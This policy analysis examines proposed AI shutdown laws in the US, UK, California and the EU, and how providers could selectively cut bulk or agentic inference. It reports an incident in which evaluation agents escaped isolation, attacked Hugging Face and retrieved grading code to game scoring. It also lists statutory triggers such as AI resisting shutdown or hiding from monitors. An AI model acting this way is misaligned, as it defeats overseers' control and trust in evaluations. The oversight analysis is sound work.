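The most detailed text is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Congress has not enacted it. The bill would give the new powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency.

The bill covers a company that runs a large AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or a programming interface, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if its development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. The department would have to update these definitions every year. As written, they exclude a model that a company runs only for its own staff, no matter how many agents the company runs on it. They also exclude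 smaller firms that host downloadable models, so bulk customers cut off by a large provider could move to those firms.

Under the bill, the department would have to make covered companies maintain the technical ability to take four actions. It would also have to consider requiring graduated measures.

| Measure | Place in the bill | Traffic it would cut |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | Required ability | Everything the model serves |
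| Terminate user access | Required ability | All requests from the users concerned |
| Suspend an account, user or "use pattern" | Required ability | Whatever the company or the department has identified as a risk |
| Shut down the system | Required ability | Everything |
| Throttle the inference rate, user access or computing power | To be considered | Depends on how the company shares out the reduction |
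| Disable or restrict a capability | To be considered | Requests that need it, such as those that use a web browser |
| Suspend the system | To be considered | Everything, for a time |
| Move dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version | To be considered | None, if the replacement works |

The power over use patterns comes closest to a selective cut. The bill doesn't define use patterns, which could plausibly include an agent's long run of requests or a batch of overnight jobs. But the power covers only patterns that risk a serious incident or a breach of the law or the provider's terms of service. Translating a million product descriptions overnight poses no such risk, so the department could hardly use this provision to stop all bulk work.

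Throttling would also affect harmless work. Suppose the department orders a provider to halve its inference rate while the provider is serving the 1,500 units of work from the earlier example, with 600 in the upper two criticality levels and 900 in the lower two. The provider could comply by halving every class, but 300 units of important work would then fail. It could also comply selectively, by serving all 600 important units and refusing 750 of the others, which would still leave 150 units of sheddable work running.

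The bill calls these graduated measures a "deployment-corrections framework", a term from *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams. The paper argues that a developer that discovers a danger after release needs options short of withdrawing the model. Its options include blocking particular users, limiting how often users can call the model, restricting its features and prohibiting some uses, with shutdown as the most drastic. The paper advises developers to prepare these measures in advance and get customers to accept that they may be used. It also warns that the approach does not work for models that anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls access. Under the bill, the government could choose the measure, a decision the paper leaves to the developer.

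### What the bill leaves out

The bill defines no class of essential traffic. Its closest provision requires the department to consider, when writing its rules, the risk that a measure "could disrupt critical infrastructure". When the department issues an order, the action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. That standard concerns the danger from the AI system, and the bill does not require the department to also weigh the harm of losing the system when it issues an order.

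Federal law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. Because the definition applies to systems and assets, not individual requests, it would not help a provider tell a hospital's triage requests from its requests for billing letters.

The department could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count, if it happened outside structured testing:

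- An AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by removing its own safety restrictions.

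Only the second kind of incident requires a minimum level of harm. Read literally, the third would include a coding agent that hid one failed test from a monitor. The exception for testing might exclude the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents because it began in an evaluation, even though the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites the break-in as a reason for the bill. A shortage of electricity or chips would not count as an incident, so the department could not use the bill to ration AI inference during a war or a heatwave.

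The graduated measures are meant for a credible risk of an incident, but the department can issue an order only once an incident has occurred. The section on orders lists the four required abilities as examples of what an order may include. Throttling is not among them, though the word "include" probably leaves room for it. A provider that disagreed could go to court, but it would have to comply in the meantime.

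A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order, which the department would then verify. The notice to users could also include a signal for client software to stop retrying. The bill sets no expiry date for orders, which matters for work such as payroll that can wait overnight but not for a week.

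The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider. The department would then have five days to answer, and if it gave no answer the request would fail. The order would stay in force throughout, so a mistaken one could last about a week before the department had to decide on it. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of its being issued. The bill gives these rights only to the company, so a hospital that lost its AI service would have to persuade the provider to challenge the order.

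The penalties would give companies a reason to cut too much. Violating the section on orders could carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. If the department ordered a provider to stop bulk work, the provider would risk the higher penalty by letting some through. If it also refused an ambulance dispatcher, it would risk no penalty under the bill unless the order specifically protected the dispatcher. Because request labels are as unreliable as described earlier, a cautious provider would refuse any request it was unsure about.

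### British proposals

In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to add clause NC12, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). The clause would allow regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre uses or deploys. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

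Shutdown is the only direction the clause names. A minister could order the shutdown of one AI system and leave the rest of the data centre running, but could not direct the operator to refuse one class of requests. A broader power to take "any other action necessary to control the risk" might include a partial cut. It applies only if the minister, or someone the minister has designated, reasonably believes that a person has broken the rules on preparing for a shutdown, or may be about to. The High Court could then vary the requirements or order compensation.

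NC12 would require more preparation from operators than the American bill would. Data centres would need equipment to carry out a shutdown and secure channels to the minister, and they would have to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before they could resume.

The government had not endorsed the clause when MPs proposed it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that members of the House of Lords were still calling for such emergency powers in September, which suggests that the bill did not yet contain them.

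The government's own amendments, proposed in August, would instead let ministers order companies in sectors such as energy, water, transport and health to stop buying from a particular supplier, restrict their use of its products, or disable equipment already installed (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). If ministers used this power against an AI provider, hospitals and water companies would lose the service while advertising agencies kept it. This is nearly the opposite of a cut that spares essential traffic, though it might be sensible if the AI system threatened the hospitals' own computers.

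In October, the government announced that it would explore changes to the bill to cover autonomous AI systems that evade human oversight (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help it investigate how AI-related cyber incidents happen, with detailed rules to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and sanction those that refuse. None of these accounts mentions a power to reduce inference. In September, Howse reported that ministers were also considering whether the government should be able to limit access to an AI system that seriously threatens national security (*UK providers face wider reporting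 under cyber bill*, 2026). Restricting access could mean a partial cut, depending on how the government drafted the power.

### California's recommendations

On 18 November 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations that would let the state require companies to shut down dangerous AI models immediately in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January.

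The recommendations also include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Unlike the shutdown power, this cap would apply to only one kind of work. To enforce it on inference, a provider would have to recognise requests that help build a new model, and many of those would look like ordinary programming.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to build in the ability to shut them down, according to a California Assembly analysis. The bill would also have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but it did not define which uses to protect. Newsom revived the idea of a shutdown requirement in a September 2026 executive order, according to Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for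 state agencies*. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, covers safety plans and incident reports, and the summary in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* lists no shutdown power.

### Powers that already exist

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable. A risk-reduction measure could in principle limit bulk or autonomous use. But the Commission can require one only after an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, so the procedure suits a problem that develops over months better than one that develops overnight. The article does not specify which users to keep serving.

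The US government may also have improvised a shutdown. Lieu's office says the Department of Commerce used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. Export law is an awkward basis for deciding which domestic requests a provider should serve.

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, US federal agencies can give a contract a priority rating. Contracts rated DX come before those rated DO, and both come before unrated work. A supplier must normally accept a rated order and delay other customers' orders if it cannot otherwise deliver on time. It must also pass the rating on to its own suppliers, much as Google's servers copy a request's criticality label into any further requests it triggers.

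The Act covers services as well as goods, and its definition of national defence includes emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, so an agency could probably rate a contract for AI inference used in disaster response. The rating would apply to the whole contract, so, like a label based on the caller's identity, it would not distinguish critical requests from less critical ones. It also only gives rated work priority, so a provider with enough capacity could meet its rated orders and keep all its bulk work running.

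The Commerce Department's rules under the Act also allow allotments, which cap how much of a product or service may go to a particular use. A cap on inference for bulk processing would fit that definition. However, the department may allocate supplies only when they are too short for defence needs and ratings can't solve the problem, or to prevent severe disruption of the wider economy. A dangerous model with plenty of spare capacity would not clearly meet either condition.

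The rules are standing regulations, but most of the powers behind them expire unless Congress renews them. The last multi-year renewal ended on 30 September 2025, so a new rating depends on whether a later extension is in force when it is issued. Some military orders can rely on other statutes that do not expire.

If a provider refused to act, officials might consider cutting its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, calls this the least precise and most costly of six possible responses. It finds that neither federal nor state officials could legally do it quickly. Backup generators and batteries might keep the system running anyway, as on-site power did at data centres twice recently when the grid connection failed. Officials would also have to find the right building. A successful power cut would stop every request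 served there, including essential ones.

### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that the triggers are vague, since the American bill doesn't define terms such as "use pattern" and "high-stakes context", and an AI system's "intention" is hard to establish. Supporters point to the graduated framework, which is meant to match the response to an incident's severity. The department could also clarify some terms in its rules, but the only definitions the bill explicitly requires it to update are those of the companies and systems covered. Whoever is in charge when an incident happens would therefore largely decide what counts as one.

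Emergency powers could also be abused. Smith objects that Britain's October amendment gives ministers very broad discretion and arrived so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it. The concern is greater for the August power, which Martin reports ministers could use without naming the supplier. Defenders can reply that these texts include checks. Under NC12, the minister would have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the American bill requires a report to Congress and allows court review.

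Those checks work best for a total shutdown, which everyone would notice. A selective order is easier to misuse quietly. For example, an order to suspend one account could target a newspaper or a political campaign without other users noticing. Publishing the classes of traffic an order affects and letting affected customers appeal would reduce this risk and help correct honest mistakes about which traffic is essential.

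The controls might fail. Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The American bill requires companies to maintain the ability to cut inference but not to rehearse doing so, and it excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. That exception might cover a throttle that didn't work in an emergency. Supporters see such requirements as less of a burden. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, quoted by Lieu's office, compares them to a car's brakes and expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers.

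NC12's compulsory exercises would partly address the problem of untested controls, but an exercise for a full shutdown only has to show that everything stops. To rehearse a selective cut, a provider would also have to show that emergency dispatchers and hospitals could still get answers while it refused their less important requests and everyone else's.

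## Telling essential AI traffic from bulk and autonomous work

A provider that wants to keep serving emergency dispatchers while refusing bulk and autonomous work has to tell the three apart. Each request arrives with a key that identifies the account, a service tier, the text for the model to read, and a list of any tools the model may use, such as a web browser. A provider can often use these to recognise bulk work and make a fair guess about whether work is autonomous, but it can rarely tell how much harm a refusal would do.

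### Work that declares itself

Batch and Flex requests are the easiest to identify because the customer has already marked them as work that can wait. OpenAI recommends Flex for testing models, adding information to databases and other work that doesn't need an immediate answer.

Bulk work at the Standard tier is harder to find. It often repeats the same instructions with different data, as when a company translates a million product descriptions. But repetition alone isn't enough to identify it, because a busy help desk also sends the same instructions with every customer's question, and somebody is waiting for each answer.

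### Signs of autonomy

OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests on to many AI providers, recognises agents by their behaviour. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) describes the method. Each month, every key gets a score from 0 to 1 based on seven weighted signals, including how often the model calls tools, how many turns there are and how much time passes between requests. Keys that score 0.5 or more count as agentic, those below 0.25 as human, and the rest as mixed. The two main groups looked very different in October 2026:

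| | Agentic keys | Human keys |
|---|---|---|
| Average turns per conversation | 112 | 6 |
| Requests that use a tool | 80% | 1% |
| Median gap between requests | 8.5 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Average tokens per request | 86,200 | About 3,500 |

Part of this difference arises because OpenRouter uses some of the same measures to sort the keys. The company warns that the label describes how a key behaves, not who is using it. A person could be closely supervising an agentic key.

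A monthly score has other weaknesses in an emergency. A new key has no history, and a company that uses one key for both its staff's chats and its agents gets one label for both. A bulk job that sends single questions without tools would lack several signs of an agent, so it might count as human.

Model providers don't necessarily have a better view. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it has "no reliable way" to link separate requests to its public API, the interface that customers' programs use, into one agent's session. Its researchers instead sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude judge from each call's context whether a human was involved. Claude found some sign of human involvement in 73%. Manual checks showed that Claude was nearly always right when it found no human, but sometimes saw one where there was none, so 73% is an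 upper limit. A person may also review the result of a seemingly autonomous call later, where Anthropic can't see it.

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own products, such as Claude Code. In early 2026 the median turn, from the user's instruction until Claude stopped, lasted about 45 seconds, while one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. An order to stop any turn after 45 minutes would have ended only about one in a thousand, each after it had run about 60 times as long as the median. The figures cover only interactive sessions, so they exclude the unattended agents that such an order would presumably target.

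### What an agent identifier can establish

Providers would have less need to guess if agents identified themselves. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes a way to do this with a pair of cryptographic keys for each agent:

1. The agent's identifier is a hash of its public key, a code computed from the key, so nobody can simply pick an identifier.
2. The agent signs each request with its private key.
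3. The organisation that receives the request checks the signature against the public key.
4. It refuses any request that comes without a key before its own agent starts work.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key sent the request, but not on whose behalf. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common sign-in standard, adds the identity of the person or agent that gave this agent its authority, and the chain of delegations back to the original user. It also defines attestation, cryptographic proof of properties such as the agent's origin and integrity. A provider could in principle use this information to trace a subagent's request back to the nurse who started the task.

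In practice, the delegation chain is the weak part. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, reviewed about 80 sources and concluded that OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorisation standard, handles a single step of delegation well but not several in a row. The most mature credentials prove that a trusted running process sent the request, but do not guarantee what it will do next. Adoption is also low. Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identity, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

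*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly distinguishes identity from reliability. A credential establishes which agent is acting, for whom and with what authority, but evidence of how well the agent performs must come from another source. Neither the credential nor that evidence shows what a request is for. Labels based on verified accounts had the same weakness.

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. NIST, the US standards agency, began a series of posts on it in August 2026 with Fisher's *Back to the Future*, followed in October by Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for establishing agents' identities across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Companies that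 sell agent platforms increasingly issue identifiers in their own formats. Many of an agent's other attributes are only partial identifiers, which narrow the possibilities to a group of agents, and *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds that agents rarely disclose all of them.

Agent identifiers seem better suited to choosing which requests to spare than which to refuse. Refusing every request that carried an identifier would give agents a reason to leave it out, and refusing every request without one would cut off people using ordinary software. But a hospital that wanted its agents spared would be glad to identify them.

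### How much AI use is automated or agentic

Published figures for the agentic share of AI traffic vary widely, partly because they are based on different measures. At OpenRouter, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens in November 2026, up from 19% in December 2025. They accounted for 54% of spending and only 21% of requests.

An order to refuse agentic keys would therefore have affected about a fifth of OpenRouter's requests, but how much computing this would have freed is less clear. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that just under 90% of agentic tokens in September were cached prompt tokens, which take much less computing than new text. The share of spending may be a better guide than the share of tokens, although it also depends on which models the agents used.

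OpenRouter's customers may not be typical either, because its data leaves out everything people send straight to a provider, including conversations in the providers' own chat apps. *State of AI* (2026), an earlier study of the platform, called its traffic a representative cross-section of how developers and end users use models, which seems too strong. OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark, put its share of the world's inference at about 1%, according to 凤凰网's *AI开始替人类调用AI！token用量已是人类5.2倍* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, when the platform handled 28 trillion tokens a week. By late November it handled 250 trillion, so the estimate may be out of date.

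Anthropic's Economic Index found in September 2025 that 77% of business use of the company's API followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat service. Automation here means that the user hands over a task with little or no further input. This differs from autonomy, because typing "translate this document" and waiting for the result counts as automation.

The measure is also fragile. Anthropic (2026) found that automation had fallen sharply in its API data for February 2026, even though Claude Code had grown to a large share of that traffic. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, which Anthropic's method labels as distinct tasks.

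The same work can look collaborative in one program and autonomous in another. Anthropic's June report (2026) compared sessions that produced a blog post or article. The median session took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork (Anthropic's agent for office work), but one human prompt in Claude Code.

| Traffic | Published share | What the data leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Business use of Anthropic's API, 2025 | 77% automated | API traffic that reaches Claude through other companies |
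| Claude.ai conversations, February 2026 (PPC Land) | 53% collaborative | API traffic |
| Tool calls on Anthropic's API, late 2025 to early 2026 | At most 73% with a person involved | Requests without tools, links between requests, later human review |
| OpenRouter, November 2026 | Agentic keys: 79% of tokens, 54% of spending, 21% of requests | Traffic sent directly to providers |

None of these categories corresponds to batch work. Providers bill for batch work separately, so they must know its volume, and a government planning a cut could ask them for it. The government would also need recent figures, because the mix of traffic can change a lot within a year. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) puts the agentic share a year earlier at 8%.

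### Why importance is mostly invisible

Suppose a hospital buys triage software from a vendor that gets its model access through a reseller's account with the AI provider. The reseller's account sends 100,000 requests an hour, of which 300 come from the hospital's emergency department. If priority depends on the account, as in the Red Hat gateway described earlier, the provider must either protect all 100,000 requests or refuse them all.

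Reading the requests would help only a little to identify essential traffic, because a description of a patient with chest pain could come from an emergency department, a nursing student or a company testing its software. Anthropic had the same problem in its study of tool calls. One cluster involved responding to fire emergencies and another retrieving patients' medical records, but the researchers could not tell live use from simulation. They also could not determine whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and they believed that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

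The vendor knows more because it can tell from its software which screen the nurse was using. It could attach a label that later requests inherit, as requests do at Google. The reseller would have to pass the label on unchanged, and the provider would have to trust a claim from a company it may have no contract with.

### Three hard cases

**An agent that monitors a power plant** works without supervision and sends requests at regular intervals day and night, so it is autonomous by every signal above. In Anthropic's study, a cluster of calls that checked the health of computer systems averaged 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. But the risk score measures the harm if the action goes wrong, not the harm if the monitoring stops. An order that cut highly autonomous, low-risk work first would therefore cut monitoring early. A plant that still has ordinary alarms and a full night shift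 could probably manage without the agent for days, but an hour might be too long if the owner has reduced the night shift because of the agent.

A hospital might send 2,000 medical scans for screening as a batch every night because the doctors only need the results in the morning. A delay of a few hours would do little harm, but if the screening were cut off for weeks, some patients would be diagnosed late. The hospital can't send only the urgent scans, because the purpose of the job is to find them.

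An engineer repairing a telephone network might direct 20 agents from one chat window, with each agent reading the logs of a different exchange. If the provider spared the chat because it looked human and cut the agents' requests because they looked autonomous, the engineer could still chat with the model but the repair would stop. If it spared everything with a person involved, it would spare up to 73% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, including a lot of trivial work.

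### A provider's own work

Some of the traffic a government might most want to stop doesn't come from customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI said, in an account Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, that on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

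This was large-scale autonomous work, and an order that named customers' accounts or the batch and Flex tiers would have missed it. In one way it should have been the easiest traffic to classify, because OpenAI had started the evaluation itself and needed no outside information about its purpose. But the company's records would have wrongly described a set of isolated test agents, so knowing who started the work and why did not reveal what the agents were doing.

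Cutting all internal work would also be a mistake. Providers use models to check customers' requests for misuse, and engineers might be using agents to contain the incident that led to the order. An exemption for safety work would protect both uses, but it would also give providers a commercial reason to label ordinary research as safety work, which an outside inspector would find hard to disprove.

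### What classification errors would cost

Even a good classifier makes many mistakes when the class it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 2%, or 20,000, are essential. A classifier spares 95% of the essential requests and wrongly spares 5% of the others:

- It spares 19,000 essential requests and cuts 1,000.
- It also spares 49,000 of the 980,000 others and cuts 931,000.
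- Of the 68,000 requests it spares, only 28% are essential.

In general, if *e* is the essential share of all requests, *s* the share of essential requests that the classifier spares and *f* the share of others that it wrongly spares, then:

essential share of spared requests = *es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*)

The provider could make the classifier stricter or more lenient. The figures for the other two classifiers in the table are equally hypothetical.

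| Classifier | Essential requests cut | Other requests spared | Essential share of spared requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (spares 80% of essential, 1% of others) | 4,000 | 9,800 | 62% |
| Medium (95% and 5%) | 1,000 | 49,000 | 28% |
| Lenient (99% and 20%) | 200 | 196,000 | 9% |

The best classifier depends on the reason for the cut. In a shortage of electricity or chips, wrongly refusing a request might lead to a death, while wrongly sparing one only uses some capacity, so the lenient classifier looks best even though 91% of what it spares is not essential. If the government is instead worried about what autonomous agents are doing, the 196,000 spared requests could include the dangerous ones.

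Request counts also don't show how much work gets through. An agentic request carries about 25 times as many tokens as a human one, according to OpenRouter's averages. If all 49,000 requests that the medium classifier wrongly spared were agentic, they would carry as many tokens as about 1.2 million human requests, though most of those tokens would probably be cached.

Classification errors compound over a long task, as random refusals do. If an essential task takes 20 requests and the classifier has an independent 95% chance of classifying each one correctly, the chance that it gets all 20 right is about 36% (0.95^20). A provider would do better to classify the task once and apply the result to every step, but that requires the link between requests that Anthropic says it lacks.

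Real errors would also be unevenly spread. A classifier might work well for most hospitals but misclassify requests from one whose software words them unusually. The 1,000 wrongly refused requests could then all come from a few places, and retrying would not help, since the classifier would probably make the same mistake again.

### Registers of essential users and the Texas blackout

A government could avoid much of this guesswork by listing essential users in advance. Electric utilities already keep such lists, but in Texas the lists were incomplete. During the February 2021 blackouts, utilities there cut power to some natural gas facilities that supplied power plants because those facilities weren't listed as critical.

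A severe freeze had disabled power plants across Texas. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the final report of the federal inquiry, found that for more than two days an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, nearly half of the Texas grid's record winter demand. At one point ERCOT, which runs the grid, had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 more megawatts from disconnecting, which could have blacked out the whole grid. It ordered power cuts that lasted nearly three days and peaked at 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power. At least 210 people died during the freeze, and most of the deaths were connected to the outages.

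Many of the state's power plants burn natural gas, which takes electricity to produce and process. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) presents the inquiry's preliminary finding that most of the gas facilities surveyed had not been listed as critical or protected in any other way. So the power cuts shut down some of the facilities that supplied the plants with fuel. Across Texas and neighbouring states, gas supply problems caused 27.3% of the outages, reductions in output and failed starts at generating units.

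The power cuts explain only part of that, because the cold also froze gas wells. The inquiry could not determine how much, since both causes occurred together and many critical facilities had not been identified. ERCOT had not anticipated the problem, according to MMUA's *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, but it had some warning. TCAP's summary of what appears to be the federal inquiry into a 2011 freeze lists a recommendation that regulators decide whether to exempt critical gas facilities from rolling blackouts.

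A register of essential AI users could easily have the same gap. Officials would think of hospitals, ambulance services and water companies, but might miss the firm whose software transcribes emergency calls or the contractor whose agents keep a water company's computers running. These suppliers would also be harder to track than gas plants, which stay in place for decades. A software firm can switch to another model or reseller in an afternoon, and the register would then protect an account that no longer carries the traffic.

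Being on a priority list doesn't guarantee service if the shortage is severe enough. When the city of Denton lost its gas supply during the freeze, it had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations.

A register would also attract false claims of importance, especially once a cut had begun and being listed was the only way to get service. Officials could check applicants beforehand, limit how much traffic each one may mark as essential, and audit a sample afterwards, with penalties for abuse. Auditing afterwards means nobody has to wait for approval in an emergency. But auditors would need to distinguish abuse from classification errors, since 72% of the requests spared by the medium classifier above were not essential even though nobody had lied about them.

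## How a selective cut of AI inference would work

Load shedding gets as much useful work as possible out of scarce capacity, so most of its tools would hinder a government that wanted AI models to do less work while capacity was plentiful.

Suppose a provider's chips can do 100 units of work an hour. Chat takes 30, agents 45 and bulk work 25, and another 15 units of agent work are queued. If the provider refuses all bulk work, a work-conserving scheduler immediately starts the queued agent work, so the total load falls only to 90. If 25 units of agent work were queued, the load would stay at 100.

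A ceiling on total work isn't enough either. If the provider caps the total at 40 units and gives bulk work the lowest priority, bulk work still runs at night. Chat drops to 10 units and agents to 20, which leaves 10 units an hour for bulk work, although the government wanted none. The provider therefore needs a hard ceiling for each class it has to reduce, enforced even when chips are idle.

llm-d's ceilings don't do this by themselves, because they depend on how full the engines are. With a ceiling of 0.6, a band of bulk work could keep otherwise idle engines 60% full all night. Rate limits come closer, because they apply whether or not the system is overloaded.

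### The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept running.

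The government may not have wanted a selective result. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told him that this was the goal. The case still suggests what could happen if an order divided traffic by importance, which providers don't record either.

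### Stopping bulk work

No provider seems to have published a procedure for a selective cut, so the order of steps here, from stopping bulk work to restoring service, is inferred from engineering practice.

Bulk work would probably be cut first, since the provider can recognise much of it and nobody is waiting for the results. The provider would refuse new batch and Flex requests, and could then cancel batches it had already accepted. According to OpenAI's *Cancel batch*, cancelling can take up to 10 minutes and leaves the customer with any results already finished. According to Anthropic's *Cancel a Message Batch*, some requests may still finish after a batch is cancelled because the system can't interrupt them.

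Both commands cancel one batch at a time. To carry out an order, a provider would need to stop every batch at once, preferably by pausing them so that customers wouldn't all have to resubmit their work. Bulk work at the Standard tier would also continue until the provider recognised it or a ceiling stopped it.

### Setting the ceilings

Providers already cap particular customers and groups when capacity runs short. *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026) reports that Google restricted Meta, a very large customer, and that this delayed some of Meta's projects. *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (Yicai Global) reports that in November 2026, users of DeepSeek's free chatbot described new daily limits and a notice giving busy servers as the reason. Neither cap covers a class of work such as agents, which is spread over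 thousands of accounts.

To cap such a class, a provider would have to divide the allowance among customers. Reducing every customer's existing rate limit by the same proportion might not reduce use enough, because many customers use far less than their limit. If a customer may send a million tokens a minute but sends only 200,000, cutting the limit to 22% still allows 220,000, so the customer is unaffected. The provider would have to base the cuts on recent use instead. That would be hard on a customer who had just had a quiet week and generous to one who had been running a lot of trivial work.

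The provider also needs a single count for each class across all its data centres. If ten gateways each admitted requests up to the full ceiling, the class could get ten times its allowance. Meta had a similar problem with an early version of Cap-and-Track, in which every worker program ran its own controller. Novotny and colleagues replaced these controllers with one leader that adds up the workers' counts every 15 seconds and sends each worker its share. A provider could enforce a class ceiling in much the same way.

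Essential traffic should not have its own cap, because it might double in an emergency. The provider could take the extra capacity from other chat traffic.

### Agents in the middle of a task

Most chat answers finish within a minute or so, but an agent may be partway through a series of actions. For example, an agent moving a patient's appointment to another clinic may have cancelled the old appointment but not yet booked the new one when the provider refuses its next request. The patient is left without an appointment, and perhaps nobody notices. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares this to chemical plants, where an abrupt stop can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set order.

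Databases group related changes into a transaction that takes effect completely or not at all. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents. It holds back actions such as sending an email until all the related steps are complete. If the task stops early, it discards the held actions and, where possible, compensates for those that have already taken effect, for instance by rebooking the old appointment. *Cordon* (2026) similarly delays irreversible actions until the system can check the whole task.

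Compensation can fail, because someone else may have taken the old appointment. Resuming the agent later is also risky. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests in which restoring an agent from a checkpoint, a saved earlier state, led it to make a payment twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents and found that only 27 included any way to undo an agent's steps.

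An AI provider usually can't add this protection itself, because the agent's tools run on the customer's computers and the provider receives only the requests to the model. But it can decide how long running tasks may continue. If the agents are the danger, the provider should refuse their requests at once and accept some half-finished work. Otherwise it could refuse new tasks and let running ones finish. An agent's request normally includes the earlier steps of its task, so a gateway could often tell a new task from a continuing one without linking separate requests. A grace period of 45 minutes would cover nearly all interactive turns in Claude Code, but some unattended agents run for much longer.

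For those, the provider could allow a few more requests and instruct the agent to reach a safe stopping point and save a record of the remaining work. Developers would have to build their agents to respond to such an instruction, and there is no common format for it. A badly behaved agent could also use its last few requests for something else.

### Refusals that stop retries

The provider can also stop the standard Python libraries of OpenAI and Anthropic from automatically retrying refused requests by including the header x-should-retry, set to "false", in the refusal. Mintlify documents this for OpenAI's library, and the code reproduced by Supermodel Tools has the same rule for Anthropic's.

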